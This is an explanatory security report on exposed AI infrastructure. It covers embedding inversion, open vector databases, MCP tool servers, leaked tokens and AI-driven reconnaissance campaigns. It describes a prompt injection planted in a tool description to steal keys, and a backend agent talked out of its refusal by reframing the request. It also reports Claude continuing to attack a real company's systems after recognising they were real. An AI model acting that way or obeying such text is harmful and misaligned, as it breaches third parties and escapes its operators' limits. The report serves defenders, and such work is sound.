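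*ctELM* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a language model to generate the original sentence from its vector, one token at a time. In 2023 Morris and colleagues published vec2text, which adds repeated correction. A first model makes a rough guess at the text, and the program embeds that guess with the same model that produced the stored vector. A second model takes the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a better guess. The program repeats this until the two vectors stop getting closer. In the best setting they reported, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

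The attacker therefore has to know which embedding model the target uses and be able to run it. The vector length in a collection's description can help identify the model. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They tested each version on five categories of text, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters per category. The table gives the share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

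| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The 47.4% figure comes from chatbot requests that contain words such as "patient" or "vaccine", not from medical records. Many of these requests may follow stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of...", and a program that has learned common phrasing could guess much of such a request with little help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes ran no comparison without the vector, so their results can't show how much of the recovered text came from it. They also didn't measure how often the program recovered names or numbers, which would often matter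 most in a leak.

They also report that the recovered prose was close to the original even when it was not identical, with a BERTScore similarity above 87 out of 100 in every prose category. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because BERTScore in its usual raw form often exceeds 80 for unrelated English sentences.

In other respects, the study may understate the risk, because the program made at most five corrections and followed one guess at a time. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that more training or a wider search might change the rates. Training the program for text-embedding-3-small took only about two and a half days on five graphics cards, and an attacker could then reuse it on any vectors from that model.

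A test on texts of up to 80 characters is weak evidence about the passages in a chatbot's database, which are often several hundred words long. It is more relevant to short entries such as search queries, chat messages and ticket titles. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving vectors the same access controls and retention rules as the original text. That seems right even if the true recovery rate is well below 47%, since an operator can't tell in advance which entries an attacker would recover.

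### How many databases and registries are exposed

The clearest counts are for Chroma. The security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases on the internet in April 2025. It requested each database's list of collections and then the data in them, and 406 (35%) returned data. The rest required a login or were empty, but UpGuard does not say how many were in each group, so the share open to strangers could be well above 35%.

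The share with sensitive contents was much lower. Most of the 406 looked like experiments, although 60% had more than one collection and one had 4,315. Several held descriptions of hotels and rental apartments, which a company might publish anyway. Another held customer support conversations, and one contained personal information about Canva Creators, who make templates for the design service Canva. Anonymous users may also be able to change an open database's contents. UpGuard demonstrated this by replacing a chatbot's documents with ones that sent users to an attacker's pages.

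In July 2025 Trend Micro (2025) reported more than 200 Chroma servers without authentication. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a later Trend Micro report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, gives 2,500 exposed Chroma servers on Shodan between September and mid-December 2025. The two figures are difficult to compare because the first covers only servers with no login and the second isn't limited to them. UpGuard's 1,170 is a better starting point, and comparing it with the 2,500 suggests growth, though the growth may be smaller than it looks because the 2,500 is a cumulative count. The same Shodan data included nearly 230,000 servers that had hosted Ollama at some point, or about 90 for every Chroma server.

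Girnus and colleagues also examined the contents of a sample of the Chroma servers. A language model on an isolated computer sorted each document into categories, and the researchers then discarded the text. The model found personal information, staff records, prices and strategy documents, but no person checked its work, and it invented categories that the researchers had to merge by hand. They advise treating the results "with a large pinch of salt". A few dozen documents appeared to be prompt injections, texts written to give a model unauthorised instructions. Strangers may have planted these in open databases, but the classifier could not distinguish planted texts from examples collected for security research.

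The age of a server's software turned out to be a poor guide to risk. Girnus and colleagues warn that many exposed Chroma servers are out of date, with version 0.6.3 from January 2025 the most common. HiddenLayer has since found a flaw that lets a stranger run code on a Chroma server, even one that requires a login, because the server acts on part of a request before checking the sender's permissions. The flaw first appeared in version 1.0.0 and was still present in 1.5.8, so servers running 0.6.3 don't have it. Of the exposed Chroma servers that HiddenLayer found on Shodan, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later.

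There are far fewer measurements of exposed Qdrant, Milvus and Weaviate databases. LeakIX scans for all three and Orca found exposed databases on several platforms, but neither gives a count. The preview of Censys's 2026 report gives no separate figure for vector databases or registries. Trend Micro reported 2,000 open Redis servers, but Redis is a general-purpose store, so many of them may hold no vectors. Organisations also keep vectors in ordinary databases such as PostgreSQL and MongoDB, as *Vector database management systems* (2023) notes, and a search for specialised products would miss those.

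There is even less evidence about registries. The thousands of tools in 404 Media's report are not a count of registries, and LeakIX says only that MLflow servers "leak full training pipelines". A future count would also have to exclude decoys, because Hammouchi and Lenzini built a framework that imitates both MLflow and Qdrant. The individual finds show that serious exposures happen, but they can't be used to calculate a rate like the one for open Ollama servers.

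### Keys to registries and databases

A registry that requires a login is still open to anyone who finds a valid access token. In December 2023 the security company Lasso reported finding more than 1,500 working tokens for Hugging Face in public code on GitHub and on Hugging Face itself. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Some also allowed changes, including to the repositories of Meta's Llama 2, so an attacker could have replaced a model that many other companies download. Lasso notified the owners, and several large companies revoked their tokens the same day.

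Leaked keys matter even more for hosted databases such as Pinecone, where the provider runs the servers and each customer has a key. Scanning internet addresses reveals little about any one customer's data, but a leaked key can give access to all of it. Dark Reading's *Hundreds of LLM Servers Expose Corporate, Health & Other Online Data* describes how Deutsch, a researcher at Legit Security, used a login flaw in Flowise, a program for building chatbots, to get into 438 servers. The servers contained Pinecone keys and GitHub tokens that could give access to private code. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) records that most of the servers affected in Legit's research have since been secured.

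A program can also disclose the key to its database. In versions before 1.10.0, AnythingLLM, a tool for searching documents with a model, returned the key to its Qdrant database from a setup address that required no login. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* reports no confirmed exploitation. If Tarnbeck had used one of these versions, a stranger could have obtained a valid key to its Qdrant database, but would still have needed a way through the firewall to use it.

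An exposed vector database can also leak credentials for other systems. Orca found one that held a company's support tickets, in which customers had included passwords so that staff could investigate a problem. Orca's researchers used the passwords to log in to customers' accounts on other platforms. Taking the database offline would not have stopped anyone who had already copied the passwords from using them until the customers changed them.

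## What agent tool servers and configuration files disclose

A tool server stores little data itself, but it holds credentials for the systems that store the data. It also describes what it can do with those credentials to any program that sends a correctly formatted request. Tarnbeck's tool server is the only part of its AI deployment that can change a booking, so the server's tool list is more useful to an outsider than the name of a model.

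### From connection to tool call

In versions of MCP from before July 2026, an agent's client, the component that handles MCP, opens a session with a tool server by sending the protocol version it supports. The server replies with its name, software version and capabilities, and sometimes with written instructions for the model. The client then requests the tool list, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a parameter schema specifying the inputs the tool accepts. When the model chooses a tool, the client calls it with values for those inputs, and the server returns the result.

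The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the session and the opening exchange. Each request now carries the protocol version, so a client can ask for the tool list or call a tool in its first message. The older exchange will probably remain common for some time, because the official TypeScript client still uses it by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The change has little effect on what a stranger can learn. If anything, servers now give their name and version more often, since the protocol recommends including them in every result.

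A server's name is weak evidence of what the server is. The protocol doesn't verify it, and the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) advises clients not to rely on it for security decisions. Scanners shouldn't rely on it either, because a decoy can use any name.

*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, points out that server descriptions are part of MCP and that one generic client can read them from any server. Someone looking for tool servers therefore doesn't need a new program for each company. Ordinary web services can publish similar descriptions, but many don't, and their formats vary.

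### What a tool catalogue reveals

Suppose an analyst at Tarnbeck wanted to check prices from the chat window, so an engineer added a third tool to the server. The catalogue might now look like this.

| Tool | Description | Inputs | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| find_consignment | "Looks up a consignment in HaulBook. Returns the recipient, delivery address and driver's mobile number." | A consignment number: "TF" and eight digits | Which booking software Tarnbeck uses, what a valid number looks like, and that the results contain personal data |
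| change_delivery_date | "Moves a delivery. Moves of more than three days need a supervisor unless override is true." | Consignment number, new date, override (true or false) | That Tarnbeck has an approval rule, and that the caller may be able to switch it off |
| query_tariffs | "Runs an SQL query. Please only read, never write." | Query (any text), database ("tariffs", "claims" or "hr_copy") | That the tool accepts any query, that its database account may be able to write, and that a copy of staff records is within its reach |

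The descriptions disclose so much because engineers write them for a model that starts with no information about the company, so they include the rules and exceptions that a new employee would need. The schemas can disclose even more. One of Tarnbeck's lists "hr_copy" as a permitted value for an input, a name that a customer could chat with the assistant for weeks without seeing.

Combinations of tools matter too. MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, an ATLAS entry, notes that a tool list can show whether an agent can send data out, such as by email. An attacker can use this to decide which of a company's agents to target. Tarnbeck's three tools can read claims but can't send them anywhere. If an engineer added a tool that emails customers, anyone who hijacked the agent could read claims and email them out.

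A catalogue can also understate what a server does. Wiz found servers where a tool passes its input to a second agent that can run commands on the backend. The schema of such a tool may show little more than a text field, and the second agent's model is the only check on requests. One of these agents refused a direct request for cloud credentials, then returned them when Wiz described the same action as routine maintenance.

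The opposite error is to assume that every listed tool works. A tool whose name suggests command execution may be an unfinished experiment, or it may require a personal token that the catalogue doesn't mention. The only way to find out is to call the tool, which most researchers avoid doing on a stranger's server.

### Listing tools and calling them

A server can let anyone list its tools and still reject anonymous calls. An open listing discloses metadata, but if it also accepts anonymous calls, a stranger can use whatever access the operator has given the server.

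That access comes from credentials stored on the tool server. Tarnbeck's booking database may have a strong password and a firewall that admits only the tool server, but neither helps if the tool server accepts calls from anyone.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still makes authorisation optional, so operators decide whether to require it (*Authorization*, 2026). Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, attributes many open servers to the protocol's history. MCP servers originally ran mostly on the user's own computer, where the operating system kept other people out, and support for remote servers was added without requiring a login by default.

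Hiding the catalogue while accepting anonymous calls would be a poor compromise, because anyone who learned a tool's name from public code could still call it. Leaving the catalogue open and protecting the calls is more useful, and has become easier to enforce. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires requests over the web to carry the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can let list requests through and demand credentials for calls without reading the rest of the message.

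The July 2026 version also requires every tool list to have a label that controls whether shared caches may keep a copy. If Tarnbeck shows staff more tools than it shows customers, it should label the staff list "private". Otherwise, a cache between the server and its users could give the staff list to a customer.

### How many servers respond to strangers

Wiz found MCP in 80% of cloud environments in 2026. About one in six of those, or roughly 13% of all the environments, exposed at least one MCP server. Of the exposed servers, about 70% returned their full tool list to an anonymous caller, 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and 10% exposed a sensitive backend. If every server that returned data also listed its tools, about three in five of the servers that listed their tools had one that an anonymous caller could use.

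One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Another gave access to an issue tracker containing security cases and passwords. Wiz also found many tools for creating, changing and deleting records, including some that manage user accounts and applications. It didn't call these tools, so we don't know what share would have worked. Wiz's percentages can't be converted into a number of exposed servers because it doesn't say how many servers or environments it examined, and its data may come mainly from its own customers.

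Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best-documented sample in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidates from the indexes FOFA and Shodan, sent each an opening MCP message, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. They manually checked 100 and found one false positive.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
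| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues then examined a random sample of the servers with no authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a customer-management server that its owner had meant to keep internal, but anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so the number of open servers that hold sensitive data can't be estimated from this one case. Wiz's 10% is the better estimate, although it comes from a different set of servers.

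The difference between Wiz's 70% and Zhou's 40.55% may also come from the choice of servers. Internet indexes include commercial tool servers, which usually require a login. Wiz looked at organisations' cloud environments, which may contain more internal servers exposed by accident.

### Servers with a login

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in at an authorisation server and approves the program, which then receives a token. MCP complicates this because a tool server can't know in advance which desktop programs, code editors and hosted agents will connect. Many authorisation servers therefore let any program register itself.

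Of the 2,428 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 1,118 advertised self-registration. The researchers could fully test 119 of these, and every one had at least one flaw, for a total of 325. On 114 servers, an anonymous program could register any return address. If an attacker did this and tricked a user into approving the program, the login code would go to the attacker. On 72 servers, the approval page did not show the return address, so even a careful user could not see where the code would go.

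The result does not show that all OAuth servers are flawed, because the study selected servers that let strangers register and then had to exclude 316 with strict corporate access controls. The 119 that remained were probably more permissive than average, and the result is not direct evidence about the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise self-registration. Exploiting these flaws also generally requires a victim to click a link and approve a request, whereas an attacker can use an open server without anyone's cooperation. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates self-registration, but existing servers can continue to use it.

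When a client without a token requests a protected resource, the server refuses but still points the client to its authorisation server. At Tarnbeck, this could reveal which company handles staff logins, and so help someone write a convincing fake login page.

### Comparing the counts

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* (2025) reported that the security company Knostic had found 1,862 exposed MCP servers through Shodan. The team checked 119 of them by hand, and all of them listed their tools without a login. The search method makes this result less surprising, because it looked for servers that had responded to an anonymous opening message and was therefore unlikely to find servers that required a login.

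In *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To*, Cruz reports a similar search by the security company Bitsight from around December 2025. Bitsight started with web addresses that showed some sign of MCP and tried three common paths on each. It found roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation and did not count the rest.

For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys built a probe that reads catalogues but never calls a tool. On 28 April 2026 it counted 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses, and by 6 May the count was over 21,000. Censys had only started collecting this data on 24 April, so most of the increase probably came from the scanner finding servers that already existed.

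| Count | Period | Starting list | Servers | Open to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | Shodan | 1,862 | All 119 checked listed their tools |
| Cruz | About December 2025 | Likely addresses from Bitsight's scans | About 1,000 | All, by definition |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published 2026 | FOFA and Shodan | 7,973 | 3,233 had no authentication |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Own scan | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
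| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | Eleven sources, including registries and public code | 464 | 106 allowed calls without credentials |

These counts depend heavily on the list each scan started from, so putting them in date order doesn't show that MCP grew rapidly and then almost vanished in July. For example, 4,823 of the services in Censys's count responded only to requests that included the right hostname, so a scan by numeric address alone would miss them. One address hosted 177 separate services, which count as 177 or as one depending on the method.

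Padilla repeated the July scan three days later and could no longer reach 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%). Some may have been offline only briefly, but many MCP servers run on hosting platforms that create and remove test deployments automatically. Servers that the study rated critical became unreachable about half as often as the others (9 of 41, compared with 184 of 423), which gives operators little reason to assume that a risky test server will soon disappear on its own.

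In Padilla's study, 106 of 464 servers (23%) allowed calls without credentials. This figure is more informative than the study's most prominent one, that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested in depth lacked OAuth. Those servers are at one point called unauthenticated in the paper, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, and a good key keeps strangers out. In Zhou's study, almost 70% of servers lack OAuth, but only 40.55% have no authentication.

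Wiz and Censys also disagree about which version of MCP exposed servers use. Wiz reports that nearly all of them used the original 2024 version, which had no authentication, and treats this as a main cause of exposure. In Censys's data, 89.4% used the March 2025 version, which supports OAuth, and only 8.3% used the original. In MCP's older connection handshake, the client proposes a version and the server normally accepts it if it can. Each company's results may therefore partly reflect the version its own scanner proposed, so neither figure is good evidence of how old the servers are.

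### What the exposed tools claim to do

Censys sorted the services it found into categories by tool name. It counted 1,056 that offered database queries, 687 that offered control of a computer, 145 that handled email or similar messages, and nine that processed payments. About 90 tools had names that plainly mean "run this command".

Censys warns that some of this may be fake. One server with "prod" and "corp" in its name was most likely a decoy. It listed what looked like database settings and API keys, but the same data appeared on 18 hosts and none of it seemed genuine.

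Padilla reports 687 tools for running commands without authentication, the same number that Censys reports for services that can control a computer. The studies counted different things on different sets of servers, and the paper doesn't comment on the match. Until someone explains it, Censys's smaller count of about 90 unambiguous names is a safer basis for an estimate.

Servers can also leak credentials in their responses. Padilla's automated tests flagged 18 of the 414 servers (4%) for this, although no one confirmed every flag by hand. Wiz describes one tool that retrieved logs containing API keys and another that returned a database's address and password.

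### Where else agent metadata appears

A scan is often unnecessary because someone has already published the server's address. MCP registries are public directories of tool servers. Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* points out that the official registry returns the network addresses of some servers to anyone who requests its list. However, on 24 July, only 296 of the 4,110 candidate addresses Padilla had from registries, code repositories, certificate logs and other sources responded as MCP servers.

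Operators can also publish a Server Card on their own website. This small file, kept at a standard address, gives a tool server's name, purpose, version, documentation and network address, so that a client can read about the server before connecting. It leaves out the tools because a server's list may change from day to day or from user to user. *MCP Server Cards* (Tiwari, 2026) described the format in September as an open proposal, but the Model Context Protocol now lists the proposal as final. The format is an optional extension, and extensions stay off unless a developer turns them on (Model Context Protocol, *MCP Extensions*).

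An Agent Card, part of a separate protocol called A2A, describes what an agent can do so that other agents can delegate work to it. It can therefore disclose abilities that a Server Card omits. Both kinds of card are meant to be read by strangers, so a company that generates them automatically for every server could reveal its internal servers.

Many companies also put an agent on their website as a chat widget, in a frame that loads from the agent platform, so the page contains the platform's address for that agent. Using a search engine that records links between websites, Zenity Labs found about 5,000 addresses of demonstration pages for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. These addresses include the agent's name and identifiers for the customer's environment.

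Hostnames can be predictable even when no one has published a link. Cruz treated "mcp" in a hostname as a strong clue because many companies name their servers that way. Some hosting services build the hostname from the name of the code project, and developers who start from a published template often keep its default name, so an outsider who knows the template can guess where copies are running.

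Finally, an outsider can ask the agent what tools it has. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of that project's threat model, lists no specific defence against this and rates the remaining risk as low because the tools are generally documented. That rating is reasonable for OpenClaw's standard tools but less convincing for tools that a company wrote for itself, like the ones at Tarnbeck. An agent's answer is less reliable than a tool list because the model can omit or invent tools, but it may include details from the agent's instructions that no tool list contains.

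An agent may disclose documents as well as tools. Zenity Labs found a public agent, built with OpenAI's Agent Builder, that returned a file of personal information from its knowledge sources. Its owner had probably added the file to help the agent answer questions, without considering who would ask them.

### Configuration files

A coding assistant is an agent that runs on a developer's computer and can edit files and run commands. Its configuration usually lists tool servers and how to start or reach each one. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool servers that run on the same computer should get credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Developers often write those settings into the configuration file, which then contains working keys in plain text.

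At Tarnbeck, an engineer's configuration file might list a server for the company's code repository with an access token, a server for the test database with its password, and the internal address of the booking tools. A second file might contain instructions such as "check changes against the copy of the claims database before deploying". The credentials are the urgent problem because a stranger can use them immediately. The addresses and instructions show how Tarnbeck's systems fit together, so they remain useful to an attacker after Tarnbeck has replaced the credentials.

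Attackers have reason to look for these files. Censys found a server, apparently built as a demonstration, with a tool presented as a way to add numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the calling model to read a code editor's list of tool servers and the user's private login key, and to pass both to the tool.

The files reach public repositories partly because teams deliberately keep them with the code so that everyone on a project has the same tools. Someone then tests a connection with a real key and saves the file. Deleting the key later doesn't remove it from the repository's history, which becomes public if the company publishes the project. The Hugging Face tokens that Lasso found in public code show that this happens to large companies too. Even without a key, the file can disclose a server's address, which is why Padilla searched GitHub for MCP configuration files.

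A web server can publish the same files by accident. It sends visitors the contents of one folder, called the web root. If a developer copies a whole project into that folder, hidden configuration files go with it, and the server may send them to anyone who requests them by name, even if no page links to them. Automated scanners try such names.

An agent's control panel can show much of the same information. Censys's count of exposed OpenClaw panels doesn't show how many opened without a login or what they would have displayed.

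### When an open catalogue is harmless

Many operators want their tool lists to be public. Cruz found open servers that only let agents search a product's public documentation, and Wiz acknowledges that many servers allow anonymous access by design. A software company that sells access to its tools will probably describe them in its manual anyway, so hiding the list would inconvenience customers without protecting anything.

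This defence holds if the descriptions contain nothing the operator would leave out of a public manual, and if each call either returns public information or requires the caller's own login. It also depends on what the server's stored credentials can access. If a documentation server's account can also read customer records, a single programming mistake could expose them.

Cruz points out that if a tool relies on a paid service, strangers can run up the operator's bill, or send so many requests that the provider blocks the operator's key. A server that offers such a tool needs usage limits even if it holds no secrets and returns only public information.

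An outsider usually can't tell whether an open catalogue is intentional. The customer-management server in Zhou's study responded the same way as a server its owner had opened on purpose. Operators are better placed to judge, but only if someone has recorded which servers are supposed to be public.

Tarnbeck could reasonably publish its two delivery tools after rewriting their descriptions and removing the override, if customers had to log in and could change only their own deliveries. The query tool belongs on a separate server that only analysts can reach, because strangers can learn about the copy of the staff records from the tool's schema without running a query.

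## What AI adds to reconnaissance

A program can copy Tarnbeck's tool catalogue in less than a second. Until recently, it took a person to infer that "hr_copy" is probably a copy of the staff records and that the query tool may be able to read it. Language models can now make some of these inferences, and attackers have begun to use them for this purpose.

### Five tasks

Reconnaissance involves collecting responses and documents, interpreting them, linking the ones that concern the same target, ranking the results, and choosing what to ask next. AI affects some of these tasks much more than others.

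| Task | What conventional tools already did | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Contact every IPv4 address and store the replies | Little, except that people with less skill can run the tools |
| Interpreting | Match replies against fixed features, such as a page title | It can make sense of text that nobody has written a rule for |
| Linking | Join records that share an exact value, such as a certificate or domain | It can suggest links from looser clues |
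| Ranking | Sort by severity score or software version | It can take into account what a system is for and what it can reach |
| Choosing the next question | Follow a sequence or rules written in advance | It can base each request on the last result |

Collecting scan data was fast long before language models. Having a model read every reply to a scan would be very expensive, and unnecessary because a fixed rule can discard nearly all of them. Attackers' agents therefore use the same scanners and indexes as everyone else.

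AI makes a larger difference to interpretation. A fingerprint rule could detect that Tarnbeck has an MCP server with three tools, but only a model or a person would notice that one tool's description mentions a way around a supervisor's approval. Anthropic's report on attackers who used its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), argues that AI makes even "unique and obscure configurations" understandable, so obscurity no longer protects a system. That is plausible for systems that return descriptions of themselves, since a model can read almost any format or language. It doesn't apply to a server that returns nothing to strangers, because the model has nothing to interpret.

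Linking matters because the useful facts about a company are often in different places. Suppose a stranger finds a model called "claims-triage" on a rented server with no domain name, and a conference talk in which J. Okafor from Tarnbeck describes a claims-sorting project. The two records share no exact value, so a conventional tool wouldn't link them, but an AI model might. An analyst could make the same connection in an afternoon, but few attackers would spend that long on each of several thousand companies.

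Weak clues, such as a shared name, can also lead a model to the wrong organisation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one incident, according to the news site GovTech, Claude Opus 4.7 targeted a real company with the same name as the fictional one and gained access to a database of production data. The model continued after recognising that the system was real, so the shared name explains only how the incident began.

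An agent differs most from a scanner in ranking and in choosing the next question. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop that observes the current state, selects an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before selecting another. Conventional scanners can also branch, for example by sending an Ollama request after finding Ollama's port, but only where a programmer anticipated the case.

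### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known use of such a loop by attackers is a campaign Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, though MITRE, in its catalogue entry, says only that a link to China is likely. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

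People chose the targets. With almost no guidance, agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, then catalogued each target's systems, examined how users logged in and looked for weaknesses. They worked on several targets at once and kept the information about each one separate. Inside one network, the agents mapped internal services and identified databases and workflow platforms as high-value systems. For other targets, they catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints.

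Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign, including the theft of data, so the figure doesn't measure reconnaissance alone. Anthropic bases the estimate on the tempo and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that some security critics were sceptical. In one example from Anthropic's report, which ran from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, mainly to review the findings and approve the attack.

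At its peak the campaign made several requests a second, which Anthropic takes as proof that a model was working autonomously. A person couldn't type that fast, but an ordinary scanner would be faster, so speed alone doesn't show that a model was choosing the requests. Anthropic has better evidence because the group used its service, where it could examine the activity directly. The group used mostly standard open-source security programs and built its own software to connect them to Claude.

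### An agent that chose its own targets

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published findings about another attacker's agent, drawn from the agent's own records. When the operator asked for a file server, the agent shared the operator's entire home folder, including session logs, target lists and keys.

The operator, a Chinese speaker, used an agent built on a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 recovered the initial task for one session in May 2026 but no later instructions. The agent used the FOFA index to find 84 servers running Langflow, a program for building AI workflows. It identified one as vulnerable and attacked it, but the attack failed because of the server's settings. The agent then judged that Langflow wasn't worth more effort, compared ten product families, and chose n8n, which had many installations, a severe flaw and popular attack code.

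The agent abandoned one product and researched another, which a conventional scanner doesn't do, but its reasoning was less impressive. It assumed that attackers were using the attack code widely because the code was popular. It also accepted FOFA's count of 647,017 n8n installations, more than five times Censys's final count for 2026. The agent sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations that FOFA placed in China and checked the version of roughly 40. Most were unreachable or didn't respond, and three ran vulnerable versions. The agent noticed only then that the attack required a form open to anyone, whereas the forms it had found required a login. It tried more than 50 other targets and broke into none.

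Although the same operator had a working agent, they had more success with manual attacks, which relied on FOFA and conventional scripts. The operator used these to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other servers. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the manual attacks used different flaws in different products.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* quotes Andy Piazza of Unit 42 as saying that AI let the operator "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns. Unit 42's report says that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, but gives no timings. Hundreds of hours seems far too high for comparing ten product families and checking 40 version numbers. Unit 42 also suggests that the agent sampled so few servers to save computing costs. If so,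 the agent was at a disadvantage, since an ordinary script could have checked all 25,209 servers cheaply.

### What Anthropic's banned accounts show

Published cases tend to be unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, and records 13,873 observations. Like ATLAS, ATT&CK treats Reconnaissance and Discovery as separate tactics.

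The accounts used AI for all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics, but the text of the analysis gives no share for Reconnaissance or Discovery. The most common group of techniques was developing attack tools, which 574 accounts (69%) used Claude for. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network.

Between the first and second halves of the year, account discovery (listing the users of a system or network) rose by 8.9% and the development of tools fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues see the rise as a sign that more attackers use AI after they have broken in. The rise is therefore weak evidence about the search for exposed servers like Tarnbeck's, which happens from outside.

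The size of the rise is also hard to judge because the text doesn't give the number of accounts in each half of the year or show whether the 8.9% allows for any difference. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to a related increase, from about 33% to 56%, in the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score.

The sample can't show how much reconnaissance involves AI, because everyone in it used Claude. It leaves out attackers who use another company's model, run an open model on their own hardware, or work without AI. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. Reconnaissance may be under-represented even among Claude users, because a request to summarise a company's job adverts looks harmless and is less likely to get an account banned than a request for malware.

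### How often the findings are wrong

An agent's findings are useful only if someone knows which ones to believe. In *Hunt Them All*, Trend Micro's Oliveira and Fiser measured this by using AI to look for flaws in more than 19,000 public repositories of MCP server code. They did not scan live servers, so the study tests how well AI interprets information rather than how well it collects it.

| Stage | Findings examined | Findings kept |
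|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the code | None yet | 17,558 |
| The same model reviews its findings more critically | 17,558 | Just over 15,000 |
| An agent with a different model checks a random sample | 2,287 | 438 |
| People check what remains | 438 | 93 |

Only about 4% of the sampled findings were exploitable. Even among the 438 that had passed every automated stage, people confirmed just 21.2%. In more than half of the 438, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could write to a database when the program already let its users do so. Oliveira and Fiser had also told the agent not to report missing logins, but it ignored that instruction in 17% of cases.

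Nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the second model rejected, so some of them may be real flaws. Oliveira and Fiser report no comparison with a conventional code scanner, which would also raise false alarms, so the study doesn't show whether the models did better or worse than older tools. They estimate about 770 exploitable flaws in the whole collection by applying the 4.1% rate to 19,000 repositories, but that rate is a share of findings. Applying it to the 15,000 findings from which they drew the sample gives about 610, near the bottom of their range of 600 to 1,650.

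A high error rate hurts defenders more than attackers. If Tarnbeck's security team received 438 warnings, it would have to investigate all of them to find the 93 real problems. An attacker can often test findings automatically and ignore the failures, although each test may leave an entry in the target's logs. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's operators still had to check Claude's results, because it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They came from 2025 models, and current ones may make fewer.

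### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Many people cited an October 2026 test of Anthropic's security as proof of how fast AI reconnaissance has become. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It was testing under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws and report them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party business software and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

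Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the third-party product (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off access the same day.

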